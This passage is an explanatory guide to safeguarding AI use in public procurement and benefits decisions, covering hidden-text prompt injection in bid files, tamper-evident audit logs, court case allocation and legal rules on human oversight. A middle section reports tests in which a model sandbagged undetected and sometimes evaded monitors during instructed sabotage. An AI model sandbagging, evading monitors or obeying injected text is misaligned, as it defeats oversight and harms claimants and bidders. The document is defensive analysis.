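**The model that reads bids should have no power to act.** It shouldn't be able to send email, change records or open other bids. David C recommends that when a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule he credits to an online discussion between Willison and another programmer. The city should also start a new session for each bid, so that text in Cedar's file can't affect how the model reads Birch's. Even with these limits, the model can return a wrong number.

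A second model can read the document independently, and if the two models return different training hours, a person checks the page. This comparison can miss a mistake that both models make. In the competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

Suppose an attack misleads each of two models one time in ten. It would mislead both one time in 100 if their failures were independent, but six times in 100 if it misleads the second model in 60% of the cases where it misleads the first. A person who reads the visible document, or a number the bidder typed into a form, provides a more independent comparison than a second model.

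### Documents that don't fit into fields

Some material has no price or number to extract. If a ministry uses a language model to summarise 5,000 comments on a draft rule, one comment might contain an instruction to leave out opponents' arguments. The ministry can have the model summarise each comment separately, so the instruction can't affect how it summarises the others. Ordinary code can then count the comments for and against, and staff can read a random sample in full. The program that combines the summaries must treat them as untrusted too, because a summary could repeat an instruction.

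The CNJ also recommends filters that block passwords, confidential data and wording that looks like a court ruling. These filters work best when a programmer can define the forbidden content in advance, and are much weaker against a summary that looks impartial but leaves out an important argument.

In a technical note for courts in the state of Minas Gerais, CIJMG (2026) calls the judge's own conduct when using AI the most effective barrier against manipulation. The CNJ also considers human supervision central, but finds it insufficient and warns that it can become a formality when courts have many cases. The CNJ's view is more convincing for hidden text, because a judge who reads the document in the usual way can't see it. Judges can supervise much more effectively if they know what the software removed and which pages support each statement.

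When the city finds Cedar's hidden text, it should preserve the original file and tell the official responsible for the tender. The official can ask Cedar for an explanation before deciding whether the tender rules allow or require its exclusion. A benefits office should be especially careful about rejecting a claim because of hidden text, since a tenant may have copied a template without knowing the text was there.

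### What to publish and what to keep secret

Critics of Diella, Albania's planned procurement system, complained that outsiders could see too little of it. Hausenkamph's example of bidders questioning a tender chatbot raises the opposite concern, that applicants will use what they learn to shape their submissions. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different details.

If the city publishes its formula and the verified facts, Cedar can recalculate its 84.7 points and a journalist can check whether the city favoured Birch. If the weights are secret, an official can choose them after seeing the bids. Publication helps companies tailor their offers, but this is often desirable, because a company that lowers its price to score better gives the city what it wants. Birch's videos are a problem because the training criterion measures the wrong thing, and secrecy would only make this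 harder for outsiders to notice.

Applicants who know the thresholds for fraud checks can stay below them. A sensible rule is to publish everything that determines who is entitled to a payment or contract, and keep secret only what determines whom the office checks.

| | Publish | Show only to an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Tenders | Entry conditions, criteria, weights, formula and the fields the model extracts | Test documents and the model's exact standing instructions |
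| Benefits | Legal conditions, kinds of data used, number of checks and error rates for different groups | Fraud thresholds, the weight of each warning sign and the selection of random checks |
| Hidden text | The rule that staff will record it and may act on it | The exact settings of the detection software |

Under this rule, a benefits office shouldn't suspend a tenant's payment merely because the claim exceeds a secret threshold. The threshold would then determine who gets paid that month, and the tenant couldn't effectively challenge it. The office can keep the threshold secret if it keeps paying while it investigates, or if an official suspends the payment for reasons the tenant can see and dispute.

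The office should also assume that some secrets will leak, and check some low-risk claims at random. If it checks 5% of them every month, someone who files a false claim each month has about a 46% chance of being checked at least once in a year, even if they know how to stay below the threshold.

Secrecy makes it easier for an insider to exempt a friend or change a threshold unnoticed. To guard against this, the office can publish a hash of its secret settings when they take effect and release the settings once they are out of use. Outsiders can then verify that these are the settings the office committed to, though they still need the auditor to confirm that it used them. The hashed file must include a long random number, because if it contained only a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, anyone could hash all 101 possible values and find the match.

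## Keeping records that cannot be altered unnoticed

A benefits office needs an audit trail so that it can tell a tenant who stopped her payment and which version of the software scored her claim. A published hash only lets the office show that it didn't swap its secret settings. The office also has to stop its own administrators from rewriting the trail, since they have the access to do it and may be the people under investigation.

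### What one record should contain

Canada's assessment questionnaire offers a good starting list of what to record. In the Government of Canada's spring 2025 text, nine of the eleven questions from 12.1 to 12.11 cover the legal authority for a decision, every recommendation the system makes, overrides by officials, the exact version, the authorised decision-maker, and changes to the model and the system. The other two cover feedback from the system's users (12.9) and a way for clients to challenge a decision (12.10).

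This invented record shows how a benefits office could cover the other nine for a single claim.

| Entry | Content | Canadian question |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and time | Housing claim 20931; record 3 of 16 March 2027, 10:42 | – |
| Legal authority | Housing Benefit Rules, section 12: the office may suspend a payment while it investigates | 12.1 |
| Material received | Form, lease and February payslip, with a hash of each; tax and population data as of 15 March | – |
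| Version | Model 4.2 and settings file 118, with a hash of each | 12.7 |
| Output | Score 0.77, threshold 0.75; recommendation to suspend payment | 12.2, 12.3 |
| Earlier runs | 9 March: score 0.71, before the payslip arrived | 12.2 |
| Main factors | No earnings on file for January; rent 30% above the district average | 12.5, 12.6 |
| What the caseworker saw | The score, both factors and the lease; she did not open the payslip | – |
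| Decision-maker | Caseworker 0417, authorised to suspend or continue payments | 12.8 |
| Decision | Payment continues; the caseworker overrode the recommendation because the tenant's employer had closed in January | 12.3 |
| Latest system change | 1 March: threshold lowered from 0.80 to 0.75; request 88, with the names of the requester, both approvers and the release manager | 12.4, 12.11 |
| Link | Hash of record 2 | – |

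The Canadian questions don't explicitly cover the material received or what the caseworker saw. Nobody can rerun the claim and check the score without the original material. An investigator also needs a record of what appeared on the caseworker's screen and what she opened, to tell whether she read the lease or just clicked a button.

Without the entry for earlier runs, an employee could rerun a friend's claim with small changes until the score drops below 0.75, then keep only the last result. Question 12.2 is about capturing all recommendations, so a department that takes it literally would keep the failed attempts too.

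Question 12.8 concerns who had the authority to make the decision, and that may not be the person who made it. If a junior employee uses a caseworker's login, the record will show the caseworker's name. The office can make this easier to discover by also recording which computer the decision came from.

None of the eleven questions covers protection against later changes, so a department could truthfully answer yes to all of them even if one administrator can edit every entry.

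### How long EU law makes logs last

The EU's AI Act sets out its logging rules for high-risk systems in three articles. The wording of Article 12 here comes from Eduverse's copy of the amended Act, and the wording of the other two comes from the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
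| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Do the same with the logs under its own control |

Article 12 is much less specific than Canada's questions. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. None of the three articles mentions tamper-evidence.

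The words "under its control" may leave a gap. When a model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold the log of versions and outputs while the office holds the log of decisions. An investigator needs both, so the contract should give the office a copy of the supplier's log.

Whether six months is long enough depends on national rules for appeals. Suppose a tenant has 30 days to appeal a decision of 16 March. The logs will still exist when she appeals, but the office could lawfully delete them in mid-September, and a tribunal might not hear her case until November. If the office decided two years later that it had overpaid her and demanded the money back, she would need records that no longer existed.

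Six months is a minimum, and a tribunal could well find that the "appropriate" period for benefits is longer. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period. A sensible rule is to keep each decision record until every deadline for challenging the decision or reclaiming money has passed, and to stop deletion as soon as an appeal or investigation begins. The office can delete bulky technical logs sooner if they add nothing to the decision record.

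### Why a model's stated reasons don't prove how it decided

The "main factors" in the invented record are only as reliable as the method that produced them. A simple scoring model adds up points, so an auditor can recalculate how much the missing January earnings contributed to the 0.77. A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text. If a hidden instruction caused it to recommend rejecting a claim, it might still cite a missing payslip as the reason, which would be plausible but false.

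Some models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps are better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on them. But they are still text the model produced, and may leave out something that affected the answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) describes this problem getting worse. Astra can control its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

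These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The company also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and saw no evidence that it hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The tests show that an auditor can't treat an innocent-looking chain of thought as proof that nothing went wrong, though they don't show that Astra would disguise its reasons when summarising a benefits claim.

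The office should store a language model's reasons as part of its output and test them when a case is disputed. If the stated reason for recommending rejection was a missing payslip, an auditor can add a payslip and run the claim 20 times on the recorded version of the model. If the model still recommends rejection almost every time, the missing payslip probably wasn't the deciding factor.

### Chaining records together

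In a *hash chain*, each record contains the hash of the record before it. The office builds one as follows:

1. It computes the hash of record 1 and copies it into record 2.
2. It computes the hash of record 2, including the copied hash, and copies the result into record 3.
3. It continues in the same way for every new record.

Suppose an administrator later changes the score in record 3. The record now has a different hash, which no longer matches the copy in record 4. He can correct that copy, but this changes the hash of record 4, so he also has to correct record 5 and every record after it. However, a short program could do this for a million records in seconds.

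The chain becomes useful when someone outside the administrator's control holds a copy of a later hash. If the office sends its newest hash to the national audit office every hour, the administrator can rewrite only the records made since the last delivery without being detected. Changing any older record will produce a mismatch. With SHA-256, a widely used method, each hash takes up 32 bytes, so a year of hourly deliveries comes to about 280 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

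The audit office should also react when a hash doesn't arrive. Someone who wants more time to rewrite the records could switch off the deliveries and blame the network.

A hash chain is awkward for checking one decision. A tenant would need every record between her own and the hash that the audit office holds, including other people's incomes and family details.

### Proving that one decision is in the trail

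A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this problem by combining hashes in pairs. For eight decisions, the office:

1. computes the hash of each record, which gives H1 to H8
2. joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives H12, H34, H56 and H78
3. does the same again, which gives H1234 and H5678
4. hashes those two together to get a single *top hash*, which it sends to the audit office for publication

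The tenant's decision is record 3. She has a copy, so she can compute H3 herself. The office gives her the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. She, or more likely her lawyer's software, then combines the hashes level by level up the tree.

| Start with | Combine with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | H4 | H34 |
| H34 | H12 | H1234 |
| H1234 | H5678 | Top hash |

If her result equals the published top hash, the trail contained her record exactly as she has it. If the office had changed even one digit of the score before building the tree, the two hashes would differ. The three hashes don't let her read anyone else's record.

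Each time the number of records doubles, the proof grows by one hash. A tree of 1,048,576 records has 20 levels of pairing, so the tenant needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity already rely on Merkle trees and hold far more entries than most benefits offices would produce.

The tenant has to get the top hash from the audit office, because the benefits office could build a second tree with a false record and give her that tree's top hash. She also needs her copy of the record soon after the decision. If the benefits office gives her one only when she appeals, it may have altered the record before building the tree, and her check would still succeed.

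### What hashes can't protect

As with incoming data, an entry can be false even if its hash matches. The office could check a caseworker's stated reason by asking employers whether they really closed, and check a recorded threshold against the settings file deposited with the audit office.

Events that were never logged are harder to detect than altered records. A Merkle proof can show that a record is in the log, but not that every decision has a record. One remedy is to compare the log with records from a system that other people run. If the payments department stopped 412 payments in March and the log contains only 409 suspensions, someone has to explain the other three. Numbering applications when they arrive, before anyone assesses them, also makes missing decisions visible.

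Privacy law may require an office to delete personal data that the tree was built to preserve. The office can delete the record and keep its hash, and the proofs for other records will still work. But someone could discover the contents of a simple record by hashing guesses until one matches. To prevent this, the office must add a different long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number along with the record.

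The office should settle with its data protection authority whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data before it builds the system. It should also log each deletion, the rule that required it and the person who approved it, so that an investigator can tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

### The Horizon scandal

The UK Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software made by Fujitsu, wasn't AI, but it shows what can happen to people when others can change their records without leaving a usable trace. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, relied on it for their accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 700 branch managers were convicted after Horizon made it appear that money was missing. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at around 1,000.

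In a 2019 judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), a High Court judge found that Fujitsu could insert, edit and delete transactions in a branch's Horizon accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. A Fujitsu witness confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had entered it.

Fujitsu's logs of its most powerful user accounts were of little help in finding out what had happened:

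| Period | What the logs recorded |
|---|---|
| Before 2009 | Nothing, because there were no such logs |
| 2009 to July 2015 | When a user logged on and off, but not what they did |
| After July 2015 | Still too little to be useful evidence of remote access, according to the experts for both sides |

One role, called APPSUP, let its holders do more or less whatever they wanted. Fujitsu's whole support unit had it for many years, although internal documents recorded that it shouldn't have. Staff used the role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day. Fujitsu's witnesses described this as support work but gave very little detail. An outside audit had identified weaknesses in these controls by 2011, but Fujitsu didn't fix them promptly.

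Some changes to branch data also had written records. But staff created a fair number of these after the event, and in many cases the person who raised the request was also supposed to monitor the change. A hash chain could have made such records harder to backdate. It would have done little for the logs from 2009 to 2015, because it would only have preserved a list of log-on times.

The subpostmasters under suspicion could see even less. They could view their own transaction logs for 42 days at first, and later for 60. Only Fujitsu's audit data showed which keys somebody had pressed in a branch, and the Post Office had to request these data from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for such requests. The Post Office also relied on Fujitsu to work out whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Fujitsu therefore held much of the evidence about its own software.

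In August 2015 the Post Office said publicly that there was "no evidence that faults with the computer system caused money to go missing". The judge found otherwise, mainly because of the many bugs he identified. He also found that remote changes had sometimes affected branch accounts, but he did not decide what had caused the shortfall in any particular branch. The logs are so poor that it may never be possible to tell how many shortfalls came from remote changes.

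The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on the human impact and on redress, on 8 July 2025, according to its *Reports and statements*. The rest was still unpublished when Rowe reported on the police investigation. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

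Better logs at Fujitsu would have helped the court, but only years after many of the convictions. Showing each remote change in the branch's own accounts straight away, with the name of the person who made it, would have been more useful because a subpostmaster could have questioned an unfamiliar entry the same day. A benefits office can do something similar by telling claimants whenever an official changes their recorded income or household details, with a delay if the message would reveal a fraud investigation.

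### Committing to a rule before the cases arrive

Sometimes a log of what happened comes too late, because somebody may have chosen the result in advance. Many courts use software to assign each new case to a random judge, so that neither the court's president nor an influential party can choose one. These draws don't need AI, but they are a simple way to explain a technique that also works for a secret fraud-detection model.

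Bulgaria has had serious trouble with software that assigns court cases at random. In March 2013, a committee of its Supreme Judicial Council watched cases being assigned at the Supreme Administrative Court, accompanied by an independent IT expert and representatives of two non-governmental organisations, according to *Huge Scandal in the Supreme Judicial Council* (2013) by BILI, a Bulgarian NGO. BILI inspected three courts and found that the programs in two of them, the Supreme Administrative Court and Sofia City Court, could be manipulated without leaving a trace. BILI's *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible* rated the third court's program adequately secure. The inspectors made few visits and lacked some information, and their findings do not show that anyone had manipulated the programs.

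More direct evidence came later from Sofia City Court, where the Council found failures in the random selection system after concerns about how the court had picked a judge for a bank's insolvency case. The court said internet problems had stopped it from sending the record of the first selection, but the Council found no evidence for this, according to BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*. The Bulgarian Judges Association called for the software, Law Choice, to be replaced immediately, as BTA reported in *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately*.

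The investigative outlet Bivol found that one juror at the same court had received 24 out of 27 cases, and reported that the Council's own inquiry confirmed the lack of random allocation. Even if only ten jurors had been available and each case needed two, a fair draw would give each juror five or six cases on average, and the chance that any of them would reach 24 is less than one in a trillion. This calculation assumes that all ten were equally available, so there could be an honest explanation if the others kept dropping out. Still, it shows how outsiders can find a suspicious pattern in published results even when the software leaves no traces.

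The European Commission recommended in 2015 that Bulgaria make its random allocation of court cases more secure, according to a Council of the EU document. BTA reported in *Justice Ministry Finds Disparate Practice in Random Case Allocation* (2021) that the ministry still found that practice varied and that some procedures went beyond the legal framework.

Kroll and co-authors, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, proposed a stronger form of protection in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. A public body can instead commit to its rule in advance and later prove that it applied that rule. A court could use their approach to assign judges like this:

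1. At noon the court publishes the drawing program and the numbered list of new cases. It also publishes a *commitment* to the list of available judges, which is a hash of that list together with a long random number. As with a benefits office's secret settings, this fixes the list without revealing it.
2. In the evening it takes a number that nobody could have known at noon, such as the result of a public lottery.
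3. The program hashes that number together with the case number, treats the result as one very large number, and divides it by the number of judges on the list. With 12 judges the remainder is between 0 and 11, and each remainder stands for one judge.

Rerunning the program always gives the same judge. With ordinary random software, a clerk who wants one particular judge out of 12 and can secretly run the draw 20 times has about an 82% chance of getting that judge.

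The court could reveal the list of judges the next day so that anyone could repeat the calculation. But the list may show that a judge is ill or has a conflict of interest, which the court may have good reasons to keep private. In that case it could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The idea is easier to see with two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be right half the time by luck, and your chance of getting 20 in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which one is red.

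Programs do something similar with arithmetic. The court would publish a proof that the committed list, the published program and the lottery result together lead to this judge. A fraud office could likewise commit to its secret model and prove to a tenant that this model gave her claim a score of 0.77. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the program. This is practical for a draw among 12 judges, but still a serious obstacle for a large language model.

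The proof can't show that the list was accurate. If a court official falsely marks eleven judges as ill, the draw will correctly select the twelfth. Someone outside the court's management therefore has to check the absences, which is easier than checking the whole program because there are only a few each day.

Poland's justice ministry has used more conventional methods. In November 2025 its undersecretary of state Mazur (2025) told parliament that the ministry had ordered a security audit of the national system for drawing judges. The audit was to cover the source code, configuration, web application and internal network, and to finish on 10 January 2026. Such an audit can find weaknesses that would let someone rig a future draw, but it can't prove that a past draw was honest unless the system kept reliable records of it.

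The Polish Ministry of Justice has also reduced the role of the draw. In cases with three judges, the system still draws the judge who leads the case, but the court's president may choose the other two by open rules that treat all judges equally, such as going through an alphabetical list in the order that cases arrive. Anyone with the list and the order of cases can check these assignments without cryptography. The ministry says there were almost no complaints in the first year. But a lawyer who knows whose turn is next may be able to time a filing to get a particular judge, which a random draw would prevent.

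## Making human review a real check

A benefits office can use its audit trail to find who wrongly stopped a tenant's payment, but by then the tenant may have missed her rent. A caseworker who reviews the system's recommendation before it takes effect can prevent the mistake, if the caseworker has time to find it and the power to reject the recommendation. Several laws rely on this kind of review, and some treat a decision differently depending on whether a person took part in it.

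### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). They also read the article as a prohibition, so it protects the tenant even if she does not object.

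The prohibition does not apply if a solely automated decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A benefits office would normally need legal authorisation, because a tenant who depends on the money is hardly free to refuse consent.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that one public agency calculates and another uses. If caseworkers nearly always suspend a payment when the score is high, the agencies may not be able to avoid Article 22 on the grounds that a different body took the final step.

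The court ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo adds that an organisation claiming a trade secret must put that claim before the competent authority or court, rather than simply refuse to explain. A supplier's wish to keep its model confidential therefore doesn't by itself justify denying the tenant an explanation.

Regulators can impose large fines for breaches. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026, citing Article 22 and the duty to inform people. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without meaningful human involvement. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines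 Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, and that Uber has changed its practices but is appealing. The fine came four years after the period it covers ended, which is a long wait for someone who has lost their income.

### The UK's test

UK law also asks whether a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains what this means in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

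- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should do all this for every decision about a person, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

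For a benefits office, approving a claim can be a significant decision too, because it gives the tenant a legal right to money. The parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies are narrower, because the Data Protection Act's section on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended from February 2026, requires the legal effect to be adverse.

These tests create an awkward incentive, because the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. In the UK, those safeguards include the right to have a person review the decision afterwards, which the ICO calls *human intervention*. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the organisation must normally respond to such a request within a month. An office that adds a nominal reviewer at the end of the process might claim that this right doesn't apply.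 The tenant might then get no proper review before the decision and have no right to one afterwards under data protection law, though she may still have an ordinary appeal.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and it expected to publish the final version that summer. A public body that relies on the draft should check whether the final text has changed the criteria. The ICO must also produce a statutory code of practice, which lawyers did not expect to take effect before 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The code was still pending in November, when Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described a separate call for evidence on AI agents.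 The ICO mentions human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging approach for agents.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, whether or not a person makes the final decision. It lists what the system must enable the people overseeing it to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What Article 14(4) covers | What a caseworker would need | How it could help against manipulation |
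|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system's abilities and limits, and monitoring it for anomalies | To know, for example, that the model has no data on employers that have closed; a way to report odd results | She may notice a sudden rise in suspensions |
| Staying aware of automation bias | Training that includes cases where the system was wrong | Only a little, because knowing about a tendency doesn't remove it |
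| Interpreting the output correctly | To know that a score of 0.77 does not necessarily mean a 77% chance of fraud | She may notice a score that doesn't fit the file |
| Deciding not to use the system, or overriding or reversing its output | Authority to continue a payment despite the score | It can stop one wrong decision |
| Intervening in the system or stopping it | A button or telephone number that halts all suspensions | It can stop every later wrong decision |

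The duties of the public body that uses the system are less clear. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, points out in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* that no provision expressly requires deployers to use high-risk systems under human oversight. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Read literally, this sets out who should oversee the system but doesn't require that anyone does. Wojdyło concludes that deployers do have the duty, because the Act's recitals and the rest of its structure make little sense otherwise. This is probably right, but a public body shouldn't depend on that reading. It can write the duty into its own rules and name the posts responsible.

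The Act also doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. If an office can reverse a decision, In Principle suggests that reviewing selected results afterwards, such as those that people challenge, may be enough. If it can't, someone should review each case before the decision takes effect. Wojdyło's example is a system that removes students from an exam for suspected cheating, since a removed student loses the chance to take it. Detention is an equivalent case in government.

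An office that reviews only the suspensions tenants challenge could therefore comply with Article 14 and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR. It has to check its procedure against both laws.

Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows EU or national law to lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where public bodies are most likely to use such systems.

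To keep the two checks separate, the second person shouldn't see the first one's answer. Even then, both can miss some kinds of tampering. Suppose someone has stored an innocent man's photograph under the name of a wanted suspect. When a camera picks the man out, two careful officers will both correctly confirm that his face matches the stored photograph. To discover the mistake, they would have to check his identity against a source other than the altered database.

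### What US agencies must provide

The US memorandum M-25-21 calls for human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but doesn't define what is suitable. It requires periodic, system-specific training for operators and, when practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. For a benefits system, the fail-safe could be a rule that payments continue if the model stops working.

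In its memo, the Executive Office of the President lets agencies use an existing process for human review and appeals after a decision. It sets no minimum time per case and doesn't ask agencies to measure how many errors reviewers catch. An agency could therefore give its staff a training course and an "override" button and reasonably claim to have followed the memo, even if nobody used the button.

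### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The experiment had three stages:

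1. The researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money.
2. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and the "fair" ones did not.
3. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one.

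The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The generic models favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The fair models removed that bias but not the bias over nationality.

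The professionals didn't follow either kind of model very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

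This aversion gives little reassurance to a public body worried about manipulation. A good reviewer would reject bad advice more often than good advice, but these professionals were about equally sceptical of both. They had also been warned, whereas someone who tampers with a fraud model won't tell caseworkers which households it now treats unfairly.

Even if altered advice changes the reviewer's choice in only 5% of cases, it changes 500 decisions out of 10,000.

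The experiment is limited evidence about public offices. The professionals were choosing strangers for small sums, and each saw 12 pairs rather than hundreds of files a week. The AI was a conventional statistical model that graded each characteristic. A language model that writes a fluent summary of the tenant's file might be more or less persuasive. The study also tested bias that people knew about, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden tampering. It still gives a good reason not to assume that experienced staff will correct a system's errors. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, similarly concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

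In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They weren't told whether their decisions or the AI's had been correct, so they couldn't learn from them. They also saw their job as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. An office can address the first two problems by training reviewers and telling them how their cases turned out. The third is harder, because a caseworker may go along with a suspicious pattern if she believes her managers want it.

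### Ben Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In his view, people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, so the oversight fails to correct the system's errors. The promise of oversight still makes a flawed system look acceptable, so a government can adopt software that it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. If something goes wrong, the blame may fall on the caseworker who accepted the system's output rather than on the people who chose the system.

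The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports the first step, at least for bias. The legal tests give some support to the second, because an office that adds a reviewer can claim that the rules on automated decisions do not apply to it. Canada also relies on a human to make the final decision at its higher impact levels.

One reply to Green is that removing the reviewers would not improve a flawed system. A caseworker who catches four of ten wrong suspensions still saves four households from losing their payments that month. Green could accept this, because he objects to governments using reviewers to justify adopting such systems. The reply counts against him only if agencies would adopt the same systems without reviewers, and some probably would.

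People may also want a human reviewer for reasons other than catching errors. *Better Together*, an article about oversight under the AI Act, connects human oversight with several aspects of fairness, including accountability and empathy. A tenant may reasonably want to explain her situation to someone who can understand it and has to answer for the decision. But the caseworker needs enough time to listen and the authority to change the result, or the tenant will only appear to have been heard.

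Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt the system. A public body can meet the second demand at reasonable cost by testing its reviewers. His objection is convincing against rules that only require a person to be present, but much weaker against an office that measures what its reviewers catch, publishes the result and switches the system off if they catch too little.

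### How many reviewers an office needs

Suppose the system makes 10,000 recommendations a month, each to continue or suspend a payment, and a caseworker has to review every one. If a proper review, which includes opening the payslip and the lease and comparing them with the score, takes 12 minutes, the reviews would take 2,000 hours a month. One-minute reviews would take about 167 hours, but a minute is only enough to read the score and a two-line summary.

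If a full-time reviewer has 125 hours a month for this work, the office needs 16 reviewers for the first kind of review and between one and two for the second. Four reviewers would have three minutes per case. An office should calculate this before it buys the system, because the supplier's promised savings may depend on one-minute reviews.

The office could spend more time on recommendations to suspend a payment, because wrongful suspensions do tenants the most immediate harm. If 1,000 of the recommendations are suspensions, it could give those 12 minutes each and the other 9,000 one minute each. This would take 350 hours, which is the work of fewer than three reviewers.

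The system's own score determines which files reviewers check carefully. Someone who lowers a friend's score from 0.80 to 0.60 therefore both keeps his payments going and limits the review of his file to one minute. The office can reduce this risk by choosing some files for careful review at random and others on grounds that don't depend on the score, such as the size of the payment.

The one-minute reviews may also fail the legal test. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK regulator, the ICO, asks whether the reviewer can exercise real influence before the decision applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. A caseworker with a minute per file may have the authority but little real influence. It would be more honest for the office to treat those 9,000 decisions as automated and count only 1,000 cases a month as checked by a human. It would then check that it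 has a legal basis for the automated decisions and give tenants the safeguards that go with them.

Someone can also weaken human review without changing the software. If a manager raises the daily target from 40 cases to 200, reviewers have four-fifths less time for each case, and the change won't appear in any log of the system's settings. The office should treat the time allowed per case as one of those settings, so that changing it requires a written reason and a second approval.

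### Designing the review

Even a caseworker with 12 minutes may spend them looking for reasons to agree with the score. The office can make this less likely by showing her the recommendation only after she has read the file and entered a provisional decision. If the two differ, she explains which one she is keeping and why. The records will then show how often she changes her decision to match the recommendation.

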